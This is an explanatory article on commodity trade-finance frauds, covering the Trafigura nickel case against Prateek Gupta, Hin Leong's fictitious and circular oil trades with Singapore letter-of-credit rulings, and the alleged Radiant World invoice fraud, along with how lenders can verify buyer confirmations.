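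From June, UIL often paid late for the cargoes it had agreed to buy back, and sometimes did not pay at all. It introduced outside buyers to Trafigura and arranged to buy the cargoes from them later. This reduced Trafigura's exposure, but it meant Trafigura was selling metal it had never seen. Several buyers later complained that they had not received nickel. By September, 8,500 tonnes of cargo had been sitting in ports for more than five months.

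In October Citi said it would want inspections if it renewed the financing. It withdrew on 27 October, before any had taken place, but Trafigura still planned to inspect. Girdhar Rathi, UIL's main trader, was willing to let a firm chosen by UIL inspect two cargoes. The Indian authorities had delisted and penalised that firm for false statements in its certificates. When Trafigura insisted on its own inspectors, Rathi objected strongly. Saini inferred that UIL had planned to get a false report from a "friendly" inspector.

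On 9 November 2022, Trafigura had a sample of containers opened in Rotterdam and found what appeared to be carbon steel. Gupta said a partner in India had swapped the metal. He also claimed to be recovering from a heart attack and complicated surgery, neither of which had happened. When Trafigura asked what was in the remaining containers, UIL sent a spreadsheet listing mostly "nickel alloys". An earlier version circulated within UIL listed the same cargoes as stainless steel.

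In February 2023 Trafigura announced a US$577 million reserve for its losses, according to *Commodity trader successful in fraudulent nickel trade claims* (2026), a summary of the case by the law firm Hill Dickinson.

### Gupta's defence

Gupta admitted that the shipping documents were false but said the scheme was Trafigura's idea. He said Oikonomou and Harshdeep Bhatia, a Trafigura trader in Mumbai, proposed it over lunch in Dubai on 5 June 2019. As he described it, Trafigura would pay the full nickel price for cargoes that might contain something cheaper, and would profit by charging UIL more interest than it paid Citi. Gupta originally alleged that many other employees knew, but after the trial began he limited the claim to these two.

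His lawyers relied on six red flags, which they said made sense only if people at Trafigura knew about the scheme.

| Red flag | Evidence | Saini's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Worried finance staff | Barthelme wrote that Trafigura had "become the bank of this company" | The staff thought that the bills of lading protected Trafigura |
| Odd commercial logic | UIL paid high interest to keep metal at sea | This showed only that UIL needed credit |
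| Long voyages | One trip from Taiwan to China was due to take 95 days | Voyages with real nickel had also been slow |
| Missing certificates of analysis | About 75% of the cargo lacked them in September 2022 | Citi did not generally ask for them either |
| No inspections | Nobody opened a container until November 2022 | The earlier, honest trades had no inspections either |
| Wrong customs codes | The code was for "other articles of nickel", not refined nickel | The written description was still nickel, and Citi had not objected |

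The strongest evidence against Gupta was in private messages. In March 2022 Bhatia repeatedly asked him to put cargo into warehouses, which would have exposed the fraud. Gupta could not explain why an accomplice would ask for this. In encrypted messages to Oikonomou, Gupta kept up the pretence that the cargoes were nickel, even though he claimed Oikonomou already knew they might not be. Before Gupta and Oikonomou met for the second time, in August 2021, Bhatia had to remind Gupta who Oikonomou was, which would be strange if Gupta had been running a fraud with him for two years.

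Trafigura's traders also had little to gain. A presentation in June 2019 predicted that business with UIL would add US$2 million to the nickel desk's profit, when the desk expected to earn at least US$55 million the following year. Gupta never suggested that Oikonomou or Bhatia would profit personally. Both pressed for the Rotterdam inspection even after Citi's withdrawal removed the original reason for it. Gupta did not mention the supposed agreement until June 2023, seven months after the containers were opened. Saini called the story an invention and found Oikonomou and Bhatia "wholly innocent of any wrongdoing".

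Saini added that the defence would have failed even if the story had been true, because a company is not treated as knowing what its employees know when they are helping an outsider to defraud it. Three of Gupta's companies also relied on contract terms that gave Trafigura 30 days after the metal arrived to report quality problems. Saini held that such terms could not excuse fraud, and that they covered disputes about the quality of nickel, not a failure to deliver any nickel.

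The red flags were therefore poor evidence that Trafigura's staff had joined the fraud, but that was no reason for a lender to ignore them. Barthelme asked in September 2020 why UIL would pay so much to finance nickel on slow voyages. His colleague Quentin LeFloch recalled that Rabobank, another bank, had asked about two containers of the same brand, in almost matching quantities, travelling in opposite directions. LeFloch thought UIL was trading "in order to use the BL [bill of lading]". Both men had noticed that the shipments served mainly to raise money. But Barthelme also gave the reason for carrying on in the same email, writing that Trafigura held the original bills and could take delivery if something went wrong.

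Trafigura could also have checked the sellers more carefully. Barthelme had heard that some of them were unrelated to UIL but was not sure. The sole director of one seller, Mine Craft, was a chef in Dubai, and the man who set up another, Spring Metal, ran a small sandwich shop in Hong Kong. Saini concluded that both were acting as fronts for Gupta. *Trafigura was victim of a nickel fraud on a grand scale*, on the news site Mining.com, reports that Gupta was well known in the metals industry as a risky counterparty.

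### Two sets of bills for one cargo

A second problem was that two parties sometimes held bills for the same cargo, which can happen whether or not the containers hold what the bills describe. Saini found that UIL sometimes issued duplicates "when the financial situation became difficult". The main examples involved the shipping lines Maersk and OOCL.

Trafigura had paid US$11.3 million for three cargoes on Maersk's ships. When it presented its bills in February 2023, it learned that another trading company, Yancoal, had also presented what appeared to be originals. The dispute lasted into 2024 while port charges mounted. In September 2023 an inspector appointed by all three companies found stainless steel coil in at least part of the cargo, and Saini inferred that the rest was not nickel either. Collecting the cargo would have cost Trafigura about another US$487,000. In October 2024 it gave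 up and told Maersk that it was treating its bills as void.

Trafigura paid US$6.6 million for nickel briquettes in two trades involving the shipping line OOCL, and it complained about the bills of lading rather than the contents of the containers. Another company, Hyphen Trading, held a second set of bills for the same cargoes. Trafigura's bills named OOCL, but OOCL investigated, concluded that it had not issued them and said it would deliver only to Hyphen. They were therefore forgeries as well as duplicates, and opening the containers would not have exposed the forgery.

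In a separate deal, Trafigura bought a cargo from UIL and resold it to Hyphen. Hyphen and OOCL both later concluded that the bill Trafigura had delivered was a fraudulent duplicate. Hyphen sued Trafigura, and a confidential settlement appears to cover both this sale and the two OOCL trades. Hyphen is still fighting Trafigura's Indian subsidiary in Singapore over another cargo for which each holds a bill.

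Saini identified Techies Logistics, UIL's freight agent in Singapore, as the link between the Maersk and OOCL bills. Maersk investigated and concluded that it had issued only one set of bills for each of its cargoes, but that Techies had printed two sets without its permission. Techies also appeared as the shipper on the OOCL bills that Hyphen received. Saini inferred that Gupta had directed one of his companies to obtain the duplicate OOCL bills through Techies. He held only Gupta and that company liable for them, because he saw no evidence that the other UIL companies had taken part. Techies was not a defendant.

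A freight agent that prints a shipping line's bills can make a second set without imitating anything. If both sets carry the same number, the line may well confirm it to anyone who asks, just as Access World could confirm that the nickel behind a copied receipt existed. In the OOCL trades, it might have worked better for a buyer to ask who had booked the shipment and who had paid the freight, which OOCL knew, and compare those names with the ones on its own bills. Even then, a correct shipper's name would not rule out a second printing of the same bill.

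The International Maritime Bureau estimates that more than 90% of suspect container bills are house bills or come from NVOCCs, the freight companies that issue bills without running ships. It therefore makes sense to check those bills more closely, but the Trafigura case shows the limits of doing so, since the bills in the examples above carried the names of large shipping lines. The estimate also covers only bills that have aroused suspicion. A genuine bill from a large line that misdescribes the contents of a sealed container may not arouse suspicion until somebody opens the container.

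### Judgment and recovery

Saini held Gupta personally liable for around US$500 million. He also ruled that Trafigura had validly cancelled its purchases of the 91 cargoes and so had a property right in the US$489.8 million it had paid for them, net of the proceeds from selling the metal. This lets Trafigura follow the money into other accounts or assets, and generally gives it priority over ordinary creditors for anything it can trace. Trafigura still has to find the money, however, and Gupta did not tell the court where it had gone. Saini inferred that he knew and was concealing it. Six of the seven companies had been dissolved or struck off, or were in liquidation, by the time of the judgment.

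Saini refused Gupta permission to appeal on 26 February 2026 (Dourou, 2026, *Metals Magnate Denied Appeal In $500M Trafigura Fraud Case*). Under English procedure, a litigant can still apply to the Court of Appeal after the trial judge refuses permission. A further stage of the proceedings will deal with tracing the money, and Trafigura told Global Trade Review's *In-depth* that it was still pursuing Gupta.

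The broker Sucden Financial is also suing him, alleging that he presented containers of low-value metal as nickel to persuade it not to enforce a debt owed by TMT Metals, one of the seven companies. 7KBW's *Sucden Financial Limited v (1) TMT Metals AG, (2) Prateek Gupta* (2026), a summary from the barristers' chambers that represented Sucden, reports that the Court of Appeal has rejected Gupta's challenge to the English courts' jurisdiction. Sucden has already won judgment against TMT Metals, but no court has yet ruled on its allegations against Gupta.

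## Reused documents and oil trades without oil

Gupta's companies sold Trafigura containers of the wrong metal, but some of the oil trades that failed in Singapore in 2020 involved no cargo at all. The contract, invoice and bill of lading named a buyer, a ship and a quantity, and a bank lent money on them. Banks find it hard to distinguish such trades from ordinary ones because oil traders routinely buy and resell cargoes they never handle. Two Singapore traders, Hin Leong and Zenrock, collapsed that year, and in the lawsuits that followed, courts considered when a bank can refuse to pay for a trade of this kind.

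### Hin Leong's hidden losses

Lim Oon Kuin, known as O.K. Lim, ran Hin Leong Trading for decades and made it one of Asia's largest fuel traders. In April 2020 he revealed that the company had hidden more than US$800 million of losses and sold oil it had pledged to banks, according to GTR's *Hin Leong's "vicious cycle" of trade finance fraud*. Hin Leong told creditors it had US$141 million of oil products, compared with US$1.28 billion in its audited accounts six months earlier, according to gCaptain's *Singapore oil trader Hin Leong failed to declare 800 million losses*.

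A court put the accounting firm PwC in charge of Hin Leong as interim judicial manager. In a preliminary report, PwC put the company's debts at about US$3.5 billion and its assets at US$257 million, according to S&P Global Platts' *Hin Leong restructuring viable only when combined with group companies, personal assets* (2020). The accounts for the year to October 2019 had overstated assets by at least US$3 billion. About US$2.2 billion of that was customer debt unlikely to be collected, and the rest was missing oil. HSBC had the largest exposure of the 23 banks involved, at about US$600 million, according to South China Morning Post's *HSBC has little chance of recouping Hin Leong losses*.

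A fictitious customer's debt should eventually be discovered because nobody pays it. PwC found that Hin Leong avoided this with a method similar to "teeming and lading", in which a company credits one customer's payment to another customer's account. Suppose customer A appears to owe US$50 million for a sale that never happened. When customer B pays US$50 million for real oil, the company records the money as A's. A's debt disappears from the books, but B still appears to owe money, so the company needs a payment from C. Hin Leong also moved money between its own bank accounts and recorded the transfers as payments from customers. Its customers therefore appeared to be paying on time, which helped it to borrow more.

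The liquidators estimate that Hin Leong was insolvent from as early as 2012. The company sued its auditor, Deloitte, for failing to notice, but in *Deloitte & Touche LLP v Hin Leong Trading (Pte) Ltd* (2026) the Singapore Court of Appeal struck out the largest part of the claim, for US$2.6 billion of trading losses.

### Two sales that never happened

The best-documented part of the fraud involved receivables finance. HSBC had agreed to buy Hin Leong's unpaid invoices at a discount. For each one, HSBC required a signed request, the sales contract, the invoice and evidence of delivery, such as a bill of lading or a certificate that oil had moved between storage tanks.

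On 19 March 2020 Hin Leong emailed HSBC the papers for a sale to China Aviation Oil, and HSBC credited it with US$56.1 million the same day. The next day Hin Leong sent the papers for a sale to Unipec, another large trader, and HSBC paid it US$55.8 million on 23 March. The Singapore Police Force's *Founder of Hin Leong Trading convicted for cheating and instigating forgery* (2024) describes both sales as "complete fabrications". Hin Leong's account was overdrawn before each payment and held slightly less than US$200,000 after it, so most of the money immediately went to repaying what Hin Leong already owed HSBC.

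A phone call to China Aviation Oil or Unipec would have exposed either sale. But HSBC had agreed to a "silent" arrangement, in which the buyer would not ordinarily learn that Hin Leong had sold the invoice, and this discouraged the bank from checking with the buyers. In the Singapore High Court's *Lim Oon Kuin and another matter v Public Prosecutor* (2026), the judge, Hoo Sheau Peng, noted that only the supposed buyers could have confirmed the contracts, and that the silence made the deception especially hard to detect.

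A contracts executive forged an email that appeared to have been sent to China Aviation Oil three weeks earlier with the terms of the sale. The head of his department told investigators that Lim had asked her to sign bills of lading for the carrier, Ocean Tankers, with a signature different from her usual one. The Hin Leong group owned both Ocean Tankers and Universal Terminal, which stored much of the group's fuel. A bank that checked the seller's papers against the carrier's or the terminal's was therefore comparing documents from the same group.

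A district judge convicted Lim in May 2024 on two counts of cheating and one of instigating forgery, and later sentenced him to 17½ years in prison. Hoo upheld the convictions on 4 March 2026 but cut the sentence to 13½ years, mainly because of Lim's age, 84, and the money HSBC had recovered. Alkhatib (2026) reports in *Remaining cheating charges against O.K. Lim withdrawn* that prosecutors then gave Lim a stern warning and withdrew the other 127 charges. On 17 July a court granted him a discharge amounting to an acquittal on those charges. The 130 charges involved a total of US$2.77 billion, and the convictions cover only about 4% of it. PwC's wider findings come from an accountant's investigation, and no criminal court has ruled on most of them.

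### One cargo in three trades

PwC also found that Hin Leong had used one cargo several times. The cargo was diesel that a tanker was due to carry from Tanjung Pelepas in Malaysia to Rotterdam in March 2020, and it appears to have supported three sets of transactions.

| Hin Leong's buyer | What happened next | Banks that issued letters of credit |
|---|---|---|
| Unipec | No resale reported | Crédit Agricole |
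| Glencore | Hin Leong bought the cargo back | Rabobank and DBS |
| Trafigura | Trafigura sold it to Winson Oil, which sold it back to Hin Leong | Natixis and OCBC |

The bills of lading for all three named the same ship and the same total cargo, and differed only in their dates. Unipec, Glencore, Trafigura and four banks later claimed the cargo or asked for more documents.

Reusing a cargo in this way takes much less work than inventing one. The forger of an imaginary shipment has to choose a ship, port, loading date, grade and quantity that are plausible together. The ship must be large enough for the cargo and must have been in that port on that day. Deutsche Bank and other lenders track ships, so a bad choice can expose the fraud. A real bill of lading already has these details right, and a bank that looks up the tanker will find it on its way to Rotterdam with a cargo on board. The fraudster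 has to change only the date and the buyer's name.

Genuine business can similarly make fictitious sales harder to detect. Hin Leong often traded with China Aviation Oil and Unipec, so it had real contracts to imitate, and HSBC had no reason to be surprised by another deal with either company. The contracts executive testified that he had worked from an earlier contract with China Aviation Oil, though the courts preferred his previous statements, which differed on who had instructed him. When Lim's family called HSBC in April 2020 to explain the two fictitious sales, they blamed confusion among their many deals with the same companies.

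A bank that pays for a trader's purchase wants to know who will buy the oil next, because that buyer's money should repay the loan. PwC found that Hin Leong had also presented 15 banks with contracts for fictitious onward sales, in connection with 58 letters of credit.

### Trades that go in a circle

The trade with Trafigura and Winson was circular, meaning that the oil, or the paperwork for it, ended up with the company that had sold it. Singapore Court of Appeal's *Winson Oil Trading Pte Ltd v Oversea-Chinese Banking Corp Ltd* (2024) sets out the timing. On the afternoon of 27 March 2020, the three companies made these sales of two shipments of gasoil (diesel fuel), each of 780,000 barrels:

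1. At 2:54pm Hin Leong sold them to Trafigura for the Singapore benchmark price plus US$2.30 a barrel.
2. At 3:19pm Trafigura sold them to Winson for the benchmark plus US$2.35.
3. At 5:10pm Winson sold them to Hin Leong for the benchmark plus US$2.35.

In just over two hours, Hin Leong had agreed to buy back its own oil at a loss of five cents a barrel, or US$39,000 on each shipment worth about US$30 million. A company that sells and rebuys a cargo can collect the sale price early while its bank promises to pay for the purchase. The loss is then a small fee for a loan, about 0.13% of the money involved. PwC found that Hin Leong's buy-backs had no apparent commercial benefit except to bring in cash.

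A circular trade also lets several banks finance one cargo at once, since each sale can have its own letter of credit. Each bank may see only its customer's purchase and the contract for the next sale. To notice the circle, a bank would need to see the whole chain of sales and find the same company at both ends. Singapore's banks later set up a shared registry of financed trades for this reason.

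Zenrock Commodities Trading also used circular trades. It initiated one involving a cargo of gasoil, according to Trade Treasury Payments' *Singapore Court rejects US$19 million deceit claim over letter of credit*. Teo and Tan explain in *Singapore Maritime and Commercial Law* that Zenrock bought the cargo from China Aviation Oil, which had bought it from Shandong Energy under a contract made the same day on matching terms. The Swiss bank Banque de Commerce et de Placements financed Zenrock's purchase. In a separate deal, Crédit Agricole issued a letter of credit for Zenrock's purchase from PPT Energy Trading, and the court found that Zenrock had committed fraud.

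A circular trade can be legitimate. A trader may sell a cargo, find that it needs one after all and buy back the same oil. The companies in the middle may know only their own supplier and customer. This made it hard for the banks to recover their money, because they had to prove that a company other than the one that arranged the circle had been dishonest.

### When a bank may refuse to pay

Fraud is the main exception to a bank's duty to pay against matching documents. The leading case is *Sztejn v J Henry Schroder Banking Corp*, decided in New York in 1941. A buyer had ordered hog bristles and arranged a letter of credit. The seller loaded a ship, obtained a bill of lading and presented its documents, but the buyer alleged that the crates contained "cowhair, other worthless material and rubbish" and asked the court to stop the payment.

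The judge accepted that banks should not ordinarily look behind the documents, and that a complaint about poor quality would not justify refusing payment. But he held that a bank need not pay a seller who had deliberately shipped rubbish, if the bank learned of the fraud before it paid. He also stressed that the party presenting the documents was in no better position than the seller. An innocent bank that had already paid for them might have had a stronger claim.

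The House of Lords confined the fraud exception to dishonest sellers in *United City Merchants v Royal Bank of Canada*, reported in 1983. The goods were loaded a day after the deadline, and the loading agents fraudulently backdated the bill of lading without telling the seller. The bank discovered this and refused to pay, but it lost the case because the seller believed the bill was accurate. Lord Diplock said that the exception applies when a seller fraudulently presents documents containing important statements that "to his knowledge are untrue".

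Under this rule, a bank must prove both that a document is false and that the company presenting it had the required state of mind. Singapore's courts also require the fraud to be in the documents, so proving that the seller cheated the buyer in some other way is not enough.

Banks have tried to avoid the question of whether the person presenting a forged document was honest by arguing that the document is a "nullity", which is worthless and cannot satisfy a letter of credit whoever presents it. English courts have rejected that argument, and Singapore's have accepted a limited version. The argument would matter a great deal to a bank that received a convincing forgery from an innocent trader, but the trial judge in the Winson case did not need to rule on it.

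### Winson and China Aviation Oil

Winson had sold the two shipments to Hin Leong, and Standard Chartered and OCBC had issued letters of credit to pay for them. *Court of Appeal upholds dismissal of Winson’s claim against OCBC and StanChart* (Pei, 2024) reports that the dispute was worth US$60.9 million. Winson did not have the original bills of lading, so it presented letters of indemnity instead. On 7 April 2020 it asked OCBC to pay for oil on the *Ocean Voyager*, and on 9 April it asked Standard Chartered to pay for oil on the *Ocean Taipan*.

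OCBC refused on 15 April, saying that no cargo had been shipped on the *Ocean Voyager*. The next day Winson gave OCBC papers for the *Ocean Taipan* instead, and later blamed an internal mix-up. On 21 April Winson gave Standard Chartered the papers for the *Ocean Voyager*, despite what OCBC had told it. Both banks refused to pay, and Winson sued.

In *Winson Oil Trading Pte Ltd v Oversea-Chinese Banking Corp Ltd* (2023), the Singapore High Court judge Andre Maniam found that Hin Leong's staff had forged the bills and that the ships had not carried the oil Winson described. He also found that by the time of its second attempts, Winson did not believe its own documents, or at least did not care whether they were true. It had seen only copies of the front pages of the bills, and no inspector's report or certificate of quality. The quantity on one bill had changed after the ship sailed. The sales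 had been arranged in advance as a set. When OCBC raised the possibility of Winson buying one cargo back, Winson was unwilling and stressed the need to check who owned the oil. Above all, Winson did not ask OCBC why it thought there was no cargo, and it lied about why it had switched ships.

The main legal argument on appeal in Crédit Agricole's case against PPT was over recklessness. The trial judge had held that a seller could be reckless and still be paid. Chambers and Partners' *Key Insights on Letters of Credit and Practical Steps for Financing Banks* explains that PPT was no "innocent bystander", but it had neither known of Zenrock's fraud nor deliberately shut its eyes to it, so Crédit Agricole could not rely on the fraud exception.

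The Singapore Court of Appeal took a stricter view of sellers in Winson's case. It relied on a definition of fraud from 1889, which covers a false statement made knowingly, without belief in its truth, or "recklessly, careless whether it be true or false". The court read "careless" as not caring about the truth, so a seller who never checks a cargo but honestly believes it exists is at most negligent and must be paid. But a seller who knows the cargo may not exist, and presents the documents without caring, has no honest belief in them and has committed fraud. Winson warned that this rule could bring trade "to a grinding halt", but the court found no sign of this in other countries that had adopted it, as GTR's *Commodity trader loses appeal in Singapore LC fraud case* reports.

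BCP was in a weaker position because it had already paid. It sued China Aviation Oil for deceit to recover US$19 million, relying on a statement in the letter of indemnity China Aviation Oil had presented. The Court of Appeal dismissed the claim in July 2025. Both cases depended on the same series of questions.

| Question | Winson | China Aviation Oil |
|---|---|---|
| What did the bank want? | To avoid paying US$60.9 million | To recover US$19 million it had paid |
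| What did the seller state in the indemnity? | That the oil was on board under valid bills, and that it had passed good title to Hin Leong | That it was entitled to possession of the bills |
| Was the statement false? | Yes | No |
| Did the seller believe it? | No, or it did not care | Yes |
| Who won? | The banks | The seller |

BCP's case failed because the court found that the statement was true and that China Aviation Oil honestly believed it, according to *Banque de Commerce et de Placements SA v China Aviation Oil*, a summary of the judgment. Either finding would have been enough. A company in the middle of a chain can be entitled to bills it has never held, because its supplier has agreed to provide them. Winson had made a more concrete promise, that particular oil was on particular ships, and the banks could prove that it was not.

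The warning to Winson also mattered, because Maniam based his finding of dishonesty on what Winson believed when it presented its documents for the second time, after OCBC had told it that there was no cargo. If OCBC had paid on 7 April, it would probably have had much more trouble proving that Winson was dishonest. A bank that doubts a cargo therefore has a good reason to tell the seller exactly what it doubts before paying, since this lets an honest seller investigate and may lead a dishonest one to incriminate itself.

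But the banks took a risk by refusing to pay, because they did not yet have some of their best evidence. It came later, from a Hin Leong employee's statements and from the liquidators of Ocean Tankers. If Hin Leong had survived, its staff and its shipping company might never have told the banks that the bills were forged. According to Conventus Law, Winson's was the first case after the two collapses in which a bank avoided paying by proving fraud.

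### What the letter of indemnity replaced

Winson and China Aviation Oil gave their letters of indemnity to a bank, not a carrier, so that the bank would pay without the bills of lading. Lawyers call this a payment letter of indemnity, and Allen & Gledhill (2025) describe it as commonplace in the oil trade. Without one, a seller in a long chain of traders would have to wait for the bills to reach it before collecting its money.

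Original bills are the documents that a seller of nonexistent oil is least likely to have. If the letter of credit had required the full set, Winson would have needed three originals. Instead, it could write a letter of indemnity based on a photocopy of a bill's front page. The bank then received a genuine letter, signed by a real company, that repeated the details of a forged bill. The missing bills should have been a warning, but the letter's purpose was to explain their absence, and nothing about the letter itself would have looked wrong.

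Indemnities also make it easier to sell one cargo several times. A second buyer who insists on the full set of original bills will discover the problem. But if three sellers each sign a letter promising that the bills exist and will follow, no bank will see a conflict until the bills fail to arrive, and it may have paid by then.

Insisting on originals would not have fully protected against Hin Leong. Its group owned the carrier, and one of its managers said she had been asked to sign the carrier's bills, so it could perhaps have produced a convincing set for any cargo. The requirement would have been more useful against a trader that had to get its bills from an independent shipping line.

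A bank that accepts an indemnity also exchanges a claim on oil for a claim on the company that signed it. That claim may be worth having if the signatory is solvent, because the letter is a contract and the bank may be able to sue for breach without proving dishonesty. Crédit Agricole argued breach of contract against PPT as well as fraud. A 2025 case about the tanker *Maersk Katalin* shows why the signatory matters. The shipping company Maersk had released a cargo without the original bills and was liable to a bank, UOB, that had rights under them. Maersk could pass the loss to Winson, which had signed the indemnity for the release. Manifold Times points out that Maersk would have been left exposed to the loss if Hin Leong had signed instead.

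## Fabricated confirmations from a real counterparty

HSBC could have exposed Hin Leong's two fictitious sales by asking the buyers. In 2026 several lenders to Radiant World, a Singapore iron ore trader, asked the buyers named on its invoices, and the buyers denied owing the money. One bank had already received an email in which a buyer appeared to promise payment, but the buyer says it never sent the email. Radiant World denies wrongdoing and no court has tried the allegations, but they illustrate when independent confirmation works and when it can be faked.

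### A trader that borrowed on its invoices

Pinkesh Nahar founded the company in 2003, and it was a fairly small iron ore trader until this decade, according to *Radiant World*, an overview of the case (Atkins, 2026). By 2025, it was reporting revenue of about US$1 billion a month.

Radiant World's most important backer was Glencore, one of the world's largest commodity traders. Claims Journal's *Glencore Faces $2 Billion Suit as It Alleges Radiant World Fraud* (2026) describes a letter from Radiant World's lawyers that cites a November 2024 WhatsApp message in which a senior Glencore trader wrote that Glencore had "basically bank rolled your entire existence for the last few years". An invoice addressed to Glencore would therefore have looked ordinary to a bank, much as Hin Leong's invoices to its regular customers did.

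Radiant World sold such invoices to lenders, and a spreadsheet that Nahar filed in court lists US$870 million outstanding to six of them, according to The Business Times' *Radiant World table shows six lenders with US$870 million exposure* (2026). It also lists 19 facilities of other kinds, such as letters of credit and repurchase deals, only one of which had a balance outstanding, of US$18 million. This fits with invoices being the weaker security, but the other lenders may have asked for their money back sooner.

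### Intesa asks the buyers

Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's biggest bank, agreed in June 2024 to buy Radiant World's invoices. In April 2026 Radiant World told the bank that one buyer was having difficulty paying, and offered to pay those invoices itself. The buyer was a large international company that had just reported strong profits, so Intesa doubted the story. It contacted all the buyers, and their "substantially unanimous" answer was that they had no record of the invoices. On 7 May Intesa reported suspected fraud to the Singapore police. This account comes from *Intesa Sanpaolo suspected Radiant invoices before Mizuho, Deutsche Bank* (Atkins, 2026), which draws on a Singapore judgment that summarises the bank's claims.

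The police report was confidential. On 11 June, 35 days after the report, the Japanese bank Mizuho signed its own agreement with Radiant World. Other lenders began investigating after 31 July, when Bloomberg reported that Glencore, Vitol and Cargill had stopped trading with the company over concerns about false invoices.

| Lender | Amount in dispute | Buyers named on the invoices | What the buyers told the lender |
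|---|---|---|---|
| Intesa Sanpaolo | US$126.1 million | Cargill, Vitol and Glencore | All three had no record of the invoices |
| Mizuho | US$95.5 million | Glencore | It had no record of them |
| Deutsche Bank | US$113.8 million | Vitol and Glencore | Vitol had no record of its six invoices |
| Jefferies fund | US$526.4 million | Glencore | It owed nothing |
| Incomlend, an invoice finance platform | US$31.7 million | Glencore | Some of the paperwork was not genuine |

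### The email to Mizuho

Mizuho bought five invoices in June for US$95.5 million and expected Glencore to pay them. Atkins (2026), in *Mizuho claims Radiant World faked Glencore emails*, sets out what the bank says happened after the Bloomberg report:

1. Radiant World emailed Glencore to ask it to confirm that it would pay, and copied Mizuho into the email.
2. Radiant World sent Mizuho what appeared to be Glencore's reply, confirming payment.
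3. Mizuho wondered why Glencore had not copied the bank into the reply, so it contacted Glencore directly to thank it.
4. Glencore answered that it had never received Radiant World's email and had no record of the debts. It later told the bank that the emails "were generated fraudulently".

If Mizuho is right, the forged reply was meant to stop the bank from demanding its money back. The reply would not have needed to be elaborate. No published account of the case reports that anyone used generative AI, and someone who had dealt with Glencore for years would have had plenty of real emails to imitate.

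Mizuho's check worked, but it came about two months after the bank had paid. Asking in June would presumably have brought the same answer. The five invoices averaged US$19 million each, so asking about every one would have cost very little by comparison. The larger obstacles are probably that the buyer may be unwilling to answer and the borrower may object to the bank asking.

### A denial that Jefferies did not believe

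The US investment bank Jefferies had the largest exposure, through a fund that bought invoices from Radiant World and from Sapphire Minmetals, a closely related trader. Jefferies had spent months pressing Glencore about overdue payments, according to The Business Times' *Inside Jefferies’ months-long tussle with Glencore over Radiant* (2026). Glencore said it owed nothing. On 1 July the general counsel of Jefferies wrote back that "flat denials" were not an acceptable response after five years of established business.

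His suspicion was reasonable, because a company that owes US$526.4 million has a motive to deny it. Admitting a debt is against a buyer's interest, so a lender can generally give an admission more weight than a denial.

Past business was a weaker argument. Hin Leong had faked a similar record, and punctual payment supports an invoice only if the lender knows the buyer made the payments. Intesa became suspicious because Radiant World offered to pay on a buyer's behalf.

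Jefferies eventually changed its mind, and its fund told a London court that many of the documents behind the unpaid invoices were false, including invoices, contracts and notices of assignment. A buyer learns from a notice of assignment that a lender now owns the debt and should receive the payment. The notice should protect the lender, because a buyer that has acknowledged it will find it hard to deny the debt later. But if the lender leaves the borrower to deliver the notice and bring back the signature, the buyer may never see it.

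### Radiant World's answer and the courts

On 15 September Glencore said publicly that it had "confirmed evidence" that Radiant World and associated companies had sent lenders false invoices and contracts, and fabricated emails from Glencore staff. Radiant World blames a commercial dispute with Glencore. The chairman of Sapphire said the two traders had sued Glencore for US$2 billion in Singapore, alleging that its withdrawal caused them heavy losses. Glencore calls the claims meritless.

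Glencore is not a neutral witness, because it has set aside US$480 million for its own losses on Radiant World, and emails between Jefferies and Glencore suggest that it had evidence of invalid invoices months before it cut ties. But Vitol and Cargill also told Intesa that they had no record of their invoices, and a dispute explains that less well than it might explain Glencore refusing to pay a genuine invoice.

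The courts have made only interim decisions. In London, the Jefferies fund obtained a worldwide order on 27 August freezing up to US$499 million of assets. Atkins (2026) reports in *Jefferies fund doubts veracity of Radiant World’s US$1bn in receivables* that the judge, Andrew Henshaw, later found a "real risk" that Radiant World, Nahar and Sapphire had not properly disclosed their assets. Radiant World said it had US$10,000 in cash, compared with US$200 million a year earlier.

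On 24 September the Singapore High Court appointed three KPMG executives as interim judicial managers to run the main operating company until the court decides whether it needs full judicial management. Radiant World had argued that it was solvent and did not need the managers. The judge, Kristy Tan, referred to a "prima facie pattern of fraudulent conduct" by management, which means the evidence suggests fraud before the other side has fully answered it. AsiaOne's *Singapore High Court judge tasks interim managers with probing suspected fraud* (2026) stresses that this assessment was preliminary. By early October, Radiant World's staff in Singapore, China and Europe were saying they had not been paid their September salaries on time, according to The Business Times' *Trader Radiant World misses salary payments for Singapore and other staff* (2026).

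### When a confirmation counts as evidence

A confirmation is useful only if a lender is more likely to receive it for a real debt than for an invented one. Suppose, for illustration, that a bank thinks there is a 5% chance that an invoice is fake, and that buyers promptly confirm 90% of real invoices. If a fraudster controls the replies and confirms fake invoices just as promptly and as often, a confirmation leaves the chance of a fake at 5%.

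- If the borrower can write the reply, a fake invoice may receive a confirmation every time. The chance that a confirmed invoice is fake is then about 5.5%, slightly higher than before the bank asked.
- If the borrower cannot influence the reply, a fake invoice might receive a confirmation 2% of the time, perhaps through a clerk's mistake. The chance that a confirmed invoice is fake then falls to about 0.1%.

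The four usual ways of asking differ mainly in who decides where the question goes.

A counterparty's email is almost useless as evidence when the borrower forwards it or sends a screenshot, because the borrower can alter the email or write all of it. When Bloomberg asked Radiant World about money that several little-known companies supposedly owed it, a spokesperson sent screenshots of emails in which three of them appeared to confirm the amounts. One of the three was Milla Sky Trading, which supposedly owed US$76 million. Its registered representative told Bloomberg that he had never heard of Radiant World, according to The Straits Times' *Obscure UAE firms hold key to Radiant World's US$1 billion in assets* (2026).

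Copying the bank into the original question adds little assurance. The "To" line of an email is text the sender supplies, and mail servers use a separate list of addresses to deliver the message. A sender can therefore show Glencore's address to the bank without sending Glencore anything. A misspelt address would have the same effect. Either would fit Glencore's statement that the email never arrived.

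If a bank replies to an address copied from the borrower's email, the message may reach the real buyer or a mailbox that the borrower has set up under a similar name. A confirmation is therefore weak evidence until the bank has checked the address against its own records, but a denial is much more informative because a borrower who controlled the mailbox would be unlikely to deny the debt. Mizuho's message of thanks was a good test for this reason. Glencore's denial would have been revealing even if Mizuho had taken the address from the suspicious email.

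The seller prepared the invoice and so chose the phone number printed on it. Calling that number feels safer because a person answers, but an accomplice with a copy of the contract could answer most of the bank's questions. Synthetic voices may make an accomplice unnecessary, as the next section discusses.

The bank can call the buyer on a number it did not get from the borrower, such as one from its own dealings with the buyer or from the buyer's published accounts. This is the only one of the four methods in which the borrower does not choose the contact, and it is easy to arrange with a company as well known as Glencore.

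### What the right number does not settle

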